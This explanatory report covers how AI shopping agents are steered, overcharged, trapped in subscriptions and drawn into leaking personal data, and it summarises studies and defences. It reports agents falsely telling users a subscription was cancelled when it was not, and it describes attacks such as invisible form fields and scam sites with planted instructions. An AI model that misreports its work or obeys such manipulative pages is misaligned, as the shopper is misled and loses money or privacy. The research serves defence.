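With paid placement, a seller pays to appear near the top of the results. This is deceptive when the advertisement isn't clearly labelled, because it can lead the agent to treat a purchased position as a sign of relevance. A company can also sell placement inside the assistant. In tests on twelve models, *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) found that asking for a neutral comparison table cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on open models and to zero on every OpenAI model, but the shopper has to know to ask for one.

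Costly defaults, such as a preselected deluxe version that costs $30 more, count as deception if the page obscures the choice. Pre-ticked extras and recurring charges work similarly, but can keep costing money after the order.

### Nine marketplaces with and without steering

Agents can be steered into bad purchases without being told anything false. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, September 2026), a study from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft Research, used nine simulated marketplaces modelled on real sites for lodging, food delivery, second-hand goods and other purchases. Each of the 52 tasks gives the agent a request with firm requirements, such as a laptop under $1,000, and preferences, such as the lowest price. Of about 70 products per task, exactly one meets every requirement and is best on every preference, so software can score the purchase without anyone having to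 weigh one preference against another.

Each task has a steered version, in which eight commercial mechanisms favour six randomly chosen products that never include the best one, and a matched control without those mechanisms. The request, catalogue and prices are identical in both, so any difference in results comes from how the marketplace presents the choice.

Five models from different developers attempted each task three times per version, giving 780 runs per version. They bought the best product in 78.6% of the control runs and 17.3% of the steered runs. The strongest model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its low reasoning setting, fell from 91.0% to 53.8%. The agents bought one of the six products that the marketplace promoted in the steered version in 62.8% of steered runs, compared with 1.3% of control runs.

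Li and colleagues also turned on one mechanism at a time in the general retail marketplace, using GPT-5.6 Sol on the low setting.

| Mechanism turned on | What the marketplace does | Best product bought, out of 60 runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | Shows results in a neutral order | 60 |
| Sponsored placement | Puts favoured products in labelled slots near the top | 38 |
| Preferential ranking | Ranks favoured products first and others lower | 45 |
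| Drip pricing | Shows the basic version's price in results and the requested version's price only on the product page | 50 |
| Defaults and bundling | Preselects or highlights add-ons, bundles and upgrades | 54 |
| Promotional framing | Adds discount badges and true reference prices | 56 |
| Friction | Adds steps to some choices and corrections | 57 |
| Trust signals | Adds badges and displays real ratings more prominently | 58 |
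| Scarcity and popularity | Shows true low-stock and high-demand messages | 59 |
| All eight | Combines all of the above | 31 |

The two mechanisms that decide what an agent sees first lowered the rate of best purchases the most, followed by the one that delays the full price. The last four mechanisms each reduced the number of best purchases by at most four in 60, which could be due to chance. The effects also overlap. The eight separate drops add up to 105 percentage points, but turning on all the mechanisms at once lowered the rate by only 48.

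CAVEAT excluded fake reviews, invented former prices and false stock warnings, and the agent could always find the full price before buying. It therefore mostly measures steering that is not deceptive, and a dishonest site could add false claims to that steering. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) reports a separate test in which nine models often bought an obviously fake deal, though Claude Opus never did.

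### Stronger models and larger catalogues

Newer models and higher reasoning settings both led to better purchases. In the general retail marketplace, with all eight mechanisms on and reasoning set to low, GPT-5 never bought the best product, GPT-5.5 bought it in 11.7% of runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 51.7%. Setting Sol's reasoning to high raised its rate to 90.0%. GPT-5.5 reached 50.0% on medium but did no better on high (48.3%). OpenAI has since released GPT-6 models, which may do better.

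But those catalogues were small. Li and colleagues built five more tasks, each with 2,112 products spread over 88 pages of results, and gave them to Sol on its high setting. It bought the best product in 90% of the control runs. In all 50 steered runs, it stopped on the first page and bought a product that met the requirements but wasn't the best available. Real marketplaces often return thousands of results, so this test may be closer to ordinary shopping than the 70-product one.

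### Three ways the agents went wrong

The agents' first failure was stopping the search too early. When the researchers moved an inferior product from its normal position into a sponsored slot, agents went from looking at it in 45 of 60 runs to looking at it in all 60, and purchases rose from 0 to 48. Greater visibility explains only a small part of this change, because most agents had looked at the product in its normal position and rejected it.

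Sol also tended to favour whichever preference came first when a request treated two as equally important, such as lightness and long battery life in a laptop. Of the products it had inspected, it bought the best on the first-named preference in 45 of 50 runs, and in 41 of 50 after the researchers reversed the order. So a shopper who asks for "durable and cheap" could pay more than one who asks for "cheap and durable".

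The third failure was buying before settling an important fact. In 23 runs the agent found the best product but rejected it after misreading, forgetting or misjudging something, most often by confusing the list price with the total price to pay. When drip pricing was the only mechanism, the smaller GPT-5.6 Terra made the wrong purchase in 35 of 60 runs, and all 35 purchases were of the drip-priced product.

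### From best choices to dollars

CAVEAT measures how often agents choose the best product, not how much money they lose. Choosing a product that costs $1 more than the best one counts the same as choosing one that costs $60 more, and in many tasks "best" depends on weight, capacity or other qualities besides price. A run in which the agent buys nothing also counts as a failure. The marketplace's interests conflict with the shopper's in every steered task, whereas a real site will sometimes promote the best offer. The 17.3% figure is therefore not an estimate of how often agents overpay on live sites.

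Li and colleagues' secondary score shows roughly how bad the failed purchases were. It runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far a purchase improves on the minimum the shopper would accept. If low price is the only preference and the budget is B, the score is

((B − p) / (B − m))²

With a $200 budget and a best price of $139, paying $150 scores 0.67 and paying $199 scores almost zero. Failed purchases in the steered marketplaces averaged about 0.11, which in this example corresponds to paying about $180. The $180 is only an illustration, because the average mixes many kinds of preference and includes purchases that broke a requirement. Still, the low average suggests that most failed purchases were not close to succeeding.

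### A fixed procedure for searching and checking

To counter these failures, Li and colleagues wrote software that guides the agent through a purchase:

1. Before browsing, the model turns the request into a fixed list of requirements, preferences and any priorities the user actually stated.
2. While browsing, it records missing or conflicting facts as unresolved instead of assuming the best.
3. Before buying, it can call a verification tool. It must quote evidence from the page that it has covered all the results, such as the total number of products. It then submits every product that meets the requirements, leaving out any that another product matches or beats on every preference and beats on at least one.
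4. The tool approves only the best candidate, and an unresolved fact that matters blocks approval. The agent then rereads the chosen listing before it pays.

On the large catalogues, the full procedure, with both the fixed list and the verification tool, raised Sol's success rate from 0% to 80% (12 of 15 runs). The tool alone reached 66.7% and the list alone 6.7%. Written instructions to follow the same procedure, without the list or the tool, reached 13.3%. On the smaller retail catalogues, Terra's success rate rose from 11.7% to 66.7% with the full procedure and to 30.0% with the instructions alone. Agents given the instructions browsed almost as long as those using the procedure, so extra browsing explains little of the gain.

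The success rate of Qwen3.5-27B, a much smaller open model, rose only from 0% to 4.2%, or two successes in 48 runs. The procedure specifies what a model must establish, but the model still has to navigate the site, read the prices correctly and report them to the tool. If it reports a wrong price, the tool can approve the wrong product. Training Qwen on a stronger model's actions raised its success rate to 22.9%, which suggests that much of its difficulty was in carrying out the steps.

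The procedure also takes 2.6 times as long as ordinary browsing. It was tested on marketplaces where every listed fact was true. It searches only the marketplace the agent is already in, so it could find the $139 listing in the shoe example but wouldn't find the same pair for $120 at another permitted store.

### Rules that compare prices

A shopper could instead tighten the hard rules. Within a $200 grocery budget, a per-item cap of $12 for a bag of coffee would stop the agent from paying $30 for one. AP2 has no constraint of this kind, so someone would have to define it.

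Pack sizes complicate even this simple rule. A $12 cap allows a 250-gram bag of coffee at $11 and blocks a 500-gram bag at $14, although the smaller bag costs $44 a kilogram and the larger one $28. Code can compare unit prices if it has reliable quantities. Leaving the comparison to a model is riskier. *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a McGill University simulation in which eight models chose the lowest unit price less often when the instruction was vague and checking product details carried a cost.

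A more ambitious rule compares each price with the market. It allows a purchase only if

p ≤ (1 + t) × b

where b is a benchmark price and t is the tolerated margin. Suppose five listings for the shoes cost $45, $139, $145, $149 and $199, and the $45 pair is fake. If b is the lowest price and t is 10%, the ceiling is $49.50 and the agent can buy only the fake. If b is the median, $145, the ceiling is $159.50, which blocks the $199 listing and allows the three fairly priced genuine pairs. But the overpriced seller can add four duplicate listings at $199. The median then becomes $199 and the ceiling rises to $218.90.

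A hard rule can handle the arithmetic, but choosing the listings for the benchmark requires deciding which products are equivalent. A maker's barcode makes this much easier for new, branded goods. Code can collect offers with the same barcode from permitted sellers, add delivery charges and find the lowest total. This would catch the $199 shoes if both listings carry the right barcode, though a counterfeiter can copy a barcode. Hotel rooms, second-hand goods and unbranded clothes have no shared identifier, so someone or something has to judge whether one offer is as good as another.

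That judgment also depends on what the shopper wants. *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026) describes a Visa test in which 22 agents bought a product that met the shopper's needs only about 57% of the time. The simulated shoppers had specific requirements, such as a television that worked with a child's games console, but didn't volunteer all of them. An agent that never learns about the console might treat a cheaper, incompatible television as equivalent. The test didn't measure overpaying, but a price benchmark based on the same incomplete request would also count the incompatible television as equivalent.

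The benchmark prices should come from recorded offers, not from a model's answer. Chatbots almost always give a number when asked what something costs, even when no store has posted that price, according to The News International's *Your AI shopping assistant may be quoting prices stores never posted* (2026). AI search may not be enough either, since *Think AI found the best deal?* (Broderick, 2026) reports a study suggesting that Google's AI Mode may not always show the lowest-priced products.

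### When agents negotiate

If prices are negotiable, the cap can raise the price the shopper pays. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models bargain over real products, including electronics and cars. Both sides knew the retail price, and the buyer had instructions to get the lowest price and not to reveal its budget unless necessary. When the budget was 20% above retail, some buyers paid more than the retail price. Typically, the seller asked for the budget early, the buyer disclosed it, and the seller based its offers on it.

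The DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 never paid above retail, so better models may avoid this mistake. Larger budgets also weakened bargaining. The average discount was almost nine percentage points smaller at the highest budget than at the lowest, although part of that gap is automatic, since a buyer whose budget is below the retail price can only afford a discounted deal.

Shoppers with weaker agents may pay more and not realise it. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents representing 69 employees traded the employees' own belongings. Buyers represented by the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 paid $2.45 less on average for the same item than those represented by Claude Haiku 4.5. The median price in the market was $12. Participants still rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference to what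 it paid.

A seller can also estimate a buyer's limit without being told it. Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, had agents shop for headphones on behalf of buyers willing to pay between $50 and $500. Another model read each conversation and guessed the limit. When the agent had only a description of the shopper's life and tastes, the guess rose by about $100 for each extra $100 in the true limit. When the agent had a confidential dollar budget, it rose by only $21. Removing personal details from the conversations barely changed the first result, because the agent's questions and choices also reflected how much the shopper would spend. The experiment measured only these guesses, so it doesn't show how much more a shopper would end up paying.

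An agent's offers can reveal its spending limit. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) gives the example of an agent with a secret $3,000 budget that offers $2,600, then $2,850, then $2,950. The increases shrink from $250 to $100. If they kept shrinking at that rate, the offers would level off at about $3,017, so a seller could guess the budget quite accurately. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) includes a transcript in which a trained seller tries three buyers and sells to the one that keeps raising its offers, for $32.50. That buyer had the highest hidden budget, $38.37.

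Knowing the buyer's limit doesn't always help the seller. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) tested five models in negotiations where both sides made offers at the same time and the deal price was the midpoint of the two offers. When only the seller knew the other side's limit, the buyer captured 58% to 70% of the available gain, compared with 50% to 56% when both knew each other's limits. Uninformed buyers opened with very low offers, while informed sellers made less aggressive opening offers and conceded more. A model that judged the sellers' messages often rated them misleading, but this didn't get the sellers better prices.

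Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model to maximise its profit as a seller, and one version pushed the average price above the buyer's limit. An enforced cap would have blocked the sales above that limit, but the seller could still have charged up to it. *Learning to Sell* (2026) likewise found that a seller trained for profit captured more of the available margin than general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4.

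Who names the price also matters. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in a simpler negotiation in which one side named a price and the other could only accept or refuse. When the seller named the price, knowing the buyer's limit increased the seller's gain in all ten models. When the buyer named it, the same knowledge left the seller's gain unchanged or lower in nine. Most online shopping resembles the first arrangement, because the store sets a price and the agent accepts or refuses it. A store that knows about a $200 cap can ask for $199. Openly asking for that price deceives nobody, but falsely claiming that everyone pays it would be deception.

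Keeping the cap from the seller therefore has some value. AP2 puts the amount limit in the payment mandate, which the merchant doesn't check, but the agent drafts that mandate and could reveal the limit in conversation. A wallet could instead hide the limit from the agent. The agent then couldn't disclose it, but would sometimes agree to a price above the limit, and the wallet would reject the payment.

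## Subscription traps and unrequested extras

An agent that finds the right product at the lowest price can still commit the shopper to a subscription or an extra they never asked for, for example by leaving a single pre-ticked box selected. In a subscription trap, a small or free first order leads to later charges through hidden terms, a default setting or obstacles to cancelling. An unrequested extra, such as a warranty or donation that the shop adds to the cart, is usually charged only once.

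A person who reads "$15 a month until you cancel" and agrees has chosen a subscription, and forgetting about it later doesn't make it a trap. The same is true of an agent told to set up a monthly coffee delivery. But even a knowingly chosen subscription becomes a trap if the seller makes it unreasonably difficult to cancel. Free trials are harder to classify. A trial deceives nobody if it states the renewal date and price beside the order button, but it misleads many buyers about the offer if it puts them behind a link.

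The best-known case involves human shoppers rather than agents. In September 2025 Amazon agreed, without admitting wrongdoing, to pay $2.5 billion to settle US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charges that it had enrolled people in Prime without their consent and made it hard to cancel. The settlement included a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds for an estimated 35 million customers, an average of about $43 each. The FTC said in its complaint that the cancellation process involved four pages, six clicks and fifteen options. Neither a $200 cap per order nor an allowlist that included Amazon would have blocked a monthly Prime fee.

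### Who starts each charge

A card subscription begins with a payment the buyer starts and continues with payments the merchant starts:

1. The agent places an order, or begins a free trial by handing over payment details. The wallet or bank checks this order against the shopper's limits.
2. By accepting the terms, the agent also lets the merchant store the card, or a substitute number for it, and charge it again.
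3. On each renewal date, the merchant sends a new charge through the card network, and the shopper's bank approves or refuses it. The agent takes no part and may not even be running.

The card industry calls the charges in the third step merchant-initiated transactions. European payment rules generally require the bank to verify the cardholder when the subscription starts, but not at each renewal.

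Suppose an agent buys a photo filter for $9.99, and the page hides that the order starts a monthly plan at the same price. If the shopper doesn't notice for two years, the merchant collects 24 × $9.99 = $239.76. The first payment is the price of the order, and the other 23, totaling $229.77, are the later charges F in a loss inside the limits. How much a limit helps depends on who enforces it and which charges they count. The table assumes the shopper buys nothing else.

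| Limit | Does it cover the renewals? | Charged over 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| $200 per order, checked when the agent buys | No | $239.76 |
| $200 in total, as an AP2 budget | No | $239.76 |
| Merchant allowlist, checked by the bank on every charge | Yes, but this merchant is on the list | $239.76 |
| $200 per month, enforced by the bank | Yes, but each month's $9.99 is within it | $239.76 |
| $200 in total on a separate card number | Yes, and the bank refuses the 21st charge | $199.80 |
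| $10 in total on a separate card number | Yes, and the bank refuses the second charge | $9.99 |

The AP2 budget belongs in the second row even though AP2 also has a recurrence rule, because that rule limits only how often the agent reuses a payment mandate, not how often the merchant may charge a card it has stored.

The budget likewise counts only payments for which the agent has closed a mandate. A renewal that the merchant starts through the ordinary card system doesn't involve a new closed mandate, so the budget still shows $9.99 spent after two years. The closed mandate has a field for the amount and an optional one for the payment date, but none for a renewal price or schedule. A card network could refuse renewals that arrive without a mandate, but the payment-mandate rules don't require it to.

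### Tests with pre-ticked boxes and sneaked items

Four research teams tested whether agents notice extras before paying. Most of the models they tested date from 2024 and 2025, so the results are better evidence of how the patterns work than of how often today's best agents fall for them.

*SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025) used 55 live websites and changed their pages as they loaded in the browser. One change added a pre-selected option, "Add Refresh+ for $99.99/yr", next to "No, thanks". Five agents attempted 313 tasks, and 29 people, with a median age of 25, each did between 10 and 20 of them. Of the 29 people, 25 thought the changes came from the websites themselves.

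*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) contains 600 tasks on generated websites and 100 on saved copies of real ones. In 90 of the generated tasks, the site used "sneaking", which includes hidden fees, automatically added items and pre-selected extras. When the dark patterns were removed from the generated tasks, every agent succeeded at least 98.7% of the time and none made the unwanted choice, so the patterns caused the failures seen when they were present.

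For *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*, Ersoy, Lee and colleagues (2026) built TrickyArena, a testbed with a shop and three other sites. The shop could add a warranty to the cart without notice. It could also show a pop-up for a free premium trial that would eventually charge the stored card. The pop-up had a prominent "continue" button and hid the way to decline behind "more options".

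The newest of the four studies is *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (Shi, Fang and Chen, 2026). It used software called WebDecept to add a donation worth 20% of the item's price to the cart. Five models attempted 45 shopping tasks.

| Test | Models | Agents that failed to avoid it | People who failed to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-selected options, live sites | GPT-5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 | 63–87% | 56% |
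| Hidden information, live sites | Same | 85–92% | 82% |
| Sneaking, generated sites | GPT-5, GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 | 50–86% | 55% |
| Sneaking, TrickyArena | GPT-4o in six agents | 0–74%, average 34% | Not tested |
| Donation in cart, WebDecept | GPT-5.1, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-VL-Plus | 100% of runs that reached the cart | Not tested |

People did badly too. Guo and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between people and any agent on any single pattern. In the tests by Cuvin and colleagues, people fell for dark patterns much less often than agents overall (31% compared with 60–79%), but they fell for sneaking more than any other category. Shoppers who are shown the cart before payment would therefore miss many of these extras.

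In the hidden-information row, Guo and colleagues counted a failure whenever the agent never opened the text that revealed a fee, even though it might still have bought the product had it known about the fee.

The 34% average for TrickyArena probably understates the risk for a competent agent, because weak agents often failed before they reached the checkout. The agent that never bought a sneaked extra completed only 31% of ordinary tasks, while the two that bought them most often, in 74% and 59% of runs, each completed more than 70%. Cuvin and colleagues saw a similar trend among Qwen2.5-VL models. Between the 3-billion-parameter and 72-billion-parameter versions, the share of dark patterns that worked rose from 38.5% to 73.7%. Task success also rose, from 11.7% to 38.6%, so part of the increase in deception may come from larger models reaching the trap more often.

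A later test, *SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026), found a lower rate. It ran 17 open-weight models, released between August 2025 and August 2026, through simulated bookings. When the page pre-ticked an extra that the user didn't want, agents bought it in 11.3% of bookings, compared with none when the box started empty. This test was easier than the earlier ones because the pages were plain text and every agent had a standing instruction to buy no unrequested extras.

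Liu's results also suggest why pre-ticked boxes work. When the user wanted the extra, agents omitted it from 40% of ordinary bookings but only 22% of bookings where the box was already ticked. Many agents seem to leave the form as they find it, which helps the user only when the default matches what they want.

### Warnings, cart checks and click filters

Even with a general warning that websites may be untrustworthy, all five models checked out with the WebDecept donation every time they reached the cart. Shi and colleagues then gave the models explicit rules, including one to confirm before checkout that the cart held only items the user had requested. The failure rate dropped to between 11% and 27%. But under these rules GPT-5.1 completed only 9% of its tasks, down from 53%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's completion rate fell from 49% to 29%, while GPT-4o's rose slightly.

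The same rules required the models to check that the total equalled the items plus shipping and tax, less any discount. When the shop inflated the total by 20%, the models still checked out in 75% to 100% of the runs that reached that total. Ordinary code can do this sum reliably if the shop supplies each amount as data.

AP2's line-item check would also catch the donation if the shop listed it as a separate item. It would miss the renewal terms on the photo filter in the earlier example, because the filter has the product ID the shopper accepted and the terms don't change the number of items. It would also miss a trial membership if the shop attached it to the shopper's account without listing it in the order.

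Shopping agents often fall for a trap even when a warning describes it exactly. Ersoy and colleagues told agents, for example, to remove the warranty before checkout, or to open "more options" and decline the trial. The agents still fell for 43% of the patterns, about a third fewer than without a warning. The test was small, with two scenarios and three runs per prompt.

Cuvin and colleagues added definitions and examples of dark patterns to the agents' instructions, which reduced the patterns' success by an average of 12%. Using a second model to examine each page and point out the pattern reduced their success by 28.6%. Both defences helped most against obvious pressure, such as countdown timers. Agents still had difficulty with patterns that took several steps to undo, even after the second model had identified them.

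In *Don't Click That*, Zhang, Hua and colleagues (2026) trained a model to judge each click before the agent makes it. During training, they weighted the penalty for approving a deceptive click ten times as heavily as the penalty for rejecting a good one. With this filter, an agent built on the UI-TARS-1.5-7B model was deceived in 1.5% of 200 tasks, down from 23.5%, and its task success rose from 43.5% to 58.0%. A smaller filter eliminated deceptive clicks but blocked so many good ones that task success fell to 35.5%.

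A pre-ticked box is difficult for this kind of filter because the agent doesn't have to click the box to add the extra. The agent clicks "Place order", which is the right button. To catch the extra, the filter would have to check everything in the order.

### When the agent tries to cancel

If a shopper discovers a subscription, an agent could limit the damage by cancelling it. Liu tested 17 models on a cancellation process that used guilt-inducing text, a retention offer, an option to pause and an exit survey. Nine of them cancelled every time.

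When the user's instructions included a sentence ruling out offers, no agent accepted an offer or a pause in 1,343 attempts. Without that sentence, agents accepted 58 offers and 110 pauses in the same number of attempts, and four models accounted for all of these. The request to cancel was identical in both versions.

Across both versions, 440 attempts ended without a cancellation, and in 184 of them the agent told the user it had succeeded. The smallest model tested, with 0.8 billion parameters, made 108 of these false reports, so the proportion would be much lower among capable models. But false reports are expensive, because a shopper who believes the subscription has ended has no reason to look for further charges. Software could reduce the risk by withholding the success message until the merchant supplies a cancellation record.

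### Subscription law in the US, UK and EU

In 2024 the FTC adopted a "click-to-cancel" rule that would have required sellers to get clear agreement to recurring charges and make cancelling as easy as signing up. According to Subscription Insider's *FTC Restarts Negative Option Rulemaking After Click-to-Cancel Vacatur*, a federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025 because the FTC had skipped a required preliminary analysis, and the agency formally restored the previous rule in February 2026. That rule dates from 1973 and covers only "prenotification plans", according to Kelley Drye's *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking with New Questions, New Branding*. In these plans, such as those run by book clubs, the seller announces each item and ships it unless the customer declines.

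The FTC has restarted its rulemaking. In March 2026 it asked for public comments, due by 13 April, on a possible new rule, according to Gibson Dunn's *FTC Restarts Negative Option Rulemaking After Eighth Circuit Vacatur* (2026). This early step imposes no new duties on sellers. Meanwhile, the agency relies on two older laws, according to Jones Day's *FTC Revives Click-to-Cancel Rule* (2026). Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive practices. The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 requires online sellers to disclose recurring charges clearly, get informed consent and offer a simple way to stop the charges. The FTC used both laws against Amazon.

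Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has fuller subscription rules, including reminders before renewals, simple cancellation and a cooling-off period after a free trial. The government postponed these rules beyond the original target of spring 2026. Under separate British regulations already in force, a customer owes nothing for an extra that a seller added through a pre-ticked box.

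EU law has a similar ban on charging for pre-ticked extras. The order button must also make the duty to pay explicit, or the consumer isn't bound by the order. Buyers generally have 14 days to withdraw from an online contract, and since 19 June 2026 sellers have had to provide an online function for doing so. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a customer can withdraw again when a free trial becomes a paid subscription, if the seller didn't clearly explain at the start that payment would follow.

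The rules against pre-ticked boxes are easy to apply when an agent is shopping, because the seller breaks them by pre-ticking the box, whoever fills in the form. Duties to disclose terms clearly are harder to apply. A notice that is obvious to a person in a screenshot may be missing from the text an agent reads, and the reverse can also happen.

### Single-use card numbers

A bank or wallet can prevent most of the $229.77 in later charges by giving the agent a card number that works for only one payment. When the merchant tries to charge $9.99 the next month, the bank refuses. This works even if the agent believed everything on the page, because the bank doesn't have to judge whether the page was honest.

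A merchant-locked card number accepts charges only from the first business that uses it, which protects the shopper if a thief steals the number. It doesn't stop renewals, because they come from that same business. To stop those, the shopper also needs a limit on total charges, such as the $10 limit in the earlier table. A substitute card number like the one in ChatGPT Wallet protects against renewals only if the issuer also restricts its reuse.

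Single-use card numbers can also block legitimate payments. A shop that sends an order in two parcels may charge separately for each, and the second charge would fail. Some free trials start with a small test charge, which can use up the number, and some merchants reject single-use numbers. A number with a total limit and an expiry date handles split shipments better, but it can still let a subscription renew if the limit is too high.

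These card numbers also don't block an extra added to the first payment. If a shop adds a $20 warranty to $150 shoes, the $170 payment is still under a $200 cap. Setting the card's limit to the expected total, including delivery and tax, would block that payment. But this requires knowing the correct total before checkout, and it wouldn't stop a free trial that charges nothing on the first day.

### A rule against recurring charges

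Another option is to refuse all recurring charges. Banks can often recognise them because merchants are supposed to label them when they use a stored card, but a dishonest merchant could submit a renewal as an ordinary purchase. A single-use card number avoids this problem because the bank refuses every later charge, whatever its label.

The rule could instead apply before the first payment. A new AP2 constraint could require the merchant's signed order to state that it creates no later charges. Code can check that the statement is there, though not that it is true. A subscription seller would fail the check unless it signed a false statement, which the shopper could then use in a dispute. Shoppers could still approve the subscriptions they want one at a time.

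### The debt after a blocked payment

Refusing a payment doesn't cancel the contract. Suppose the hidden terms commit the buyer to twelve months at $9.99, or $119.88 in total. A single-use card number blocks every charge after the first, but the merchant can still claim the remaining $109.89, add a late fee or pass the debt to a collection agency.

The shopper may not owe the money. A court could find that hidden terms never became part of the contract, and under EU law a consumer is not bound by an order if the order button concealed the duty to pay. But arguing only that the agent agreed, and not the shopper, is a weak defence. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did.

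The shopper would then have to contest the claim, though the amount may not be worth the effort. A wallet could help by notifying the shopper of every refused renewal, with the merchant's name and the original order. Otherwise the shopper may not learn of the subscription until a demand for payment arrives.

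## Personal data handed to a permitted seller

A seller can collect a shopper's personal data without selling anything. Suppose an agent is comparing mattresses, and one permitted shop shows its delivery charge only after a visitor enters a name, phone number, home address and date of birth. The agent fills in the form, finds the charge too high and buys elsewhere, but the shop now has the shopper's details.

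Payment limits don't apply to this exchange because it involves no order or payment, so lowering a spending cap doesn't help. The harm counts under N in the loss formula. A merchant allowlist that covers only payments doesn't confine the data to listed sellers, since the agent can type into any site it visits.

Disclosure is also hard to undo. A refund returns money, but a shopper who asks a seller to delete their date of birth can't check whether copies remain or retrieve any that the seller has passed on.

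Personal data reaches sellers by four routes: forms that request more than the order needs, false reasons for requesting it, details the agent volunteers in searches or chat, and inferences from what the agent clicks. Giving a false reason is deception, and so is making optional form fields look compulsory. When an agent volunteers details or clicks revealing options on an honest site, the leak is the agent's own mistake, but a dishonest seller can design a chat or menu to draw out the same details.

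### Whether a disclosure fits its setting

In 2004, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed a test for such cases called contextual integrity. Under this test, a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of the setting it came from. *SPILLAGE* (Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) summarises the test as considering who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what type it is and on what terms it is shared. For example, a patient expects a doctor to discuss a diagnosis with a specialist but not with the patient's employer.

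Sharing a delivery address is usually appropriate, because the shop and the courier need it to deliver the parcel. It is not appropriate if the shopper is buying an e-book, or if the shop sells the address to an advertiser.

A wine merchant has a reason to request a buyer's date of birth, because it has to establish that the buyer is old enough, but a shoe shop does not. Even for the wine merchant, a reliable yes-or-no answer would disclose less. Code could release the date only when the order contains alcohol, provided the seller categorizes its products honestly.

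In the third case, a shopper with diabetes tells the agent about numb feet so that it can find suitable shoes. Telling the agent serves that purpose, but whether the agent should tell the shop depends on the shop and the shopper. The agent could request seamless, extra-deep shoes without naming the condition, though even that request hints at the diagnosis. A specialist fitter might give better advice if they knew about the condition.

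Contextual integrity identifies what an agent must consider, but someone still has to know the norms and apply them. Part of this is working out what data a task requires when the user has described the task in ordinary language, which *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) calls the "semantic boundary problem."

### Forms and the reasons they give

In *Do Phone-Use Agents Respect Your Privacy?* (2026), leaving optional boxes empty was the hardest of three privacy tests for every model, even though no task depended on filling them.

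Cheong, Zhang and colleagues (*GapLeak*, 2026) tested what happens when the seller also gives a reason to share extra information. In one task, an agent had to return a purchase to an online store. The honest and manipulated forms had the same required and optional fields, but the manipulated form spread them over several steps and suggested that extra information could reduce follow-up or improve coordination. It contained no instruction to abandon the user's task, so a prompt-injection filter would have had little to detect.

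The researchers scored each completed return from 0 to 100 by averaging two measures, the share of sensitive categories the agent disclosed and the same share weighted by sensitivity. Each model had ten attempts at each form.

| Model | Disclosure score, honest form | Disclosure score, manipulated form | Returns completed on manipulated form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6 | 91.9 | 10 |
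| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 85.8 | 8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 24.0 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last two zeros are based on only three completed returns in total, so they are weak evidence of those models' discretion. Sonnet also submitted 76% of the available details about other people, such as household members. Some of the disclosed data came from the user's store account, and a retailer that ran both the account and the return form would already have it. The harm is greater when a marketplace holds the account and an independent seller runs the form.

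Missing information made some agents disclose more. When the user's notes lacked a detail that the return form required, Haiku opened more of the account's sensitive pages, and its disclosure score rose from 0 to 58.1. In a job-application task, three models instead invented an email address, which leaked nothing, but the applications failed.

Roy, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *I Strongly Suspect This Website Is a Scam*, tested four models on 91 scam sites they had built. They gave each model a profile that included a US social security number, a payment card and a password, and compared four levels of privacy guidance over about 7,500 sessions. Without guidance, the agents submitted at least one of the most sensitive items in 72.7% of sessions. When instructed to stop before each submission and consider whether the site was safe, the agents still submitted at least one of these items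 in 49.4% of sessions.

Under that strongest instruction, agents that had described a site as suspicious still submitted such data 35.9% of the time, so a defence triggered by warnings in the agent's reasoning would be unreliable. Countdown timers and other signs of urgency, which are common in scams aimed at people, made no statistically significant difference. The leak rates don't carry over to ordinary shops, because these sites existed to steal data and some also used prompt injection.

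*EIA* (Liao, Mo and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier attack that hid the form from human view. The attack added invisible fields to copies of real web pages, with text presenting them as the right place to enter, for example, the recipient's name. A script sent off whatever the agent typed and then removed the field. Over 177 steps from realistic tasks, the best version captured the targeted item up to 70% of the time. A slightly visible version captured the user's entire request 16% of the time. The attack relied on planted instructions and was tested on models that are now old, but it shows that checking a screenshot isn't enough to establish where the data goes.

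### Details volunteered in searches and chat

Agents also pass on facts that the purchase doesn't require. In tests with ten shopping prompts, Roh and colleagues found that Perplexity's Comet browser pasted large parts of users' messages into other companies' search boxes. Brave's AI browser and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas searched with only the relevant details.

Paraphrased secrets are harder to detect. He, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Indistinguishable Agents*, built a simulated store whose chat assistant asks about the customer's circumstances. They gave each shopper two versions with the same request and different private facts. In one example, a shopper who wanted cheap gardening gloves had a collapsed pension fund in one version and a small side business in the other. Another model saw everything the store saw and guessed which version was real. If p is the share of correct guesses, the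 store's advantage is

|2p − 1|

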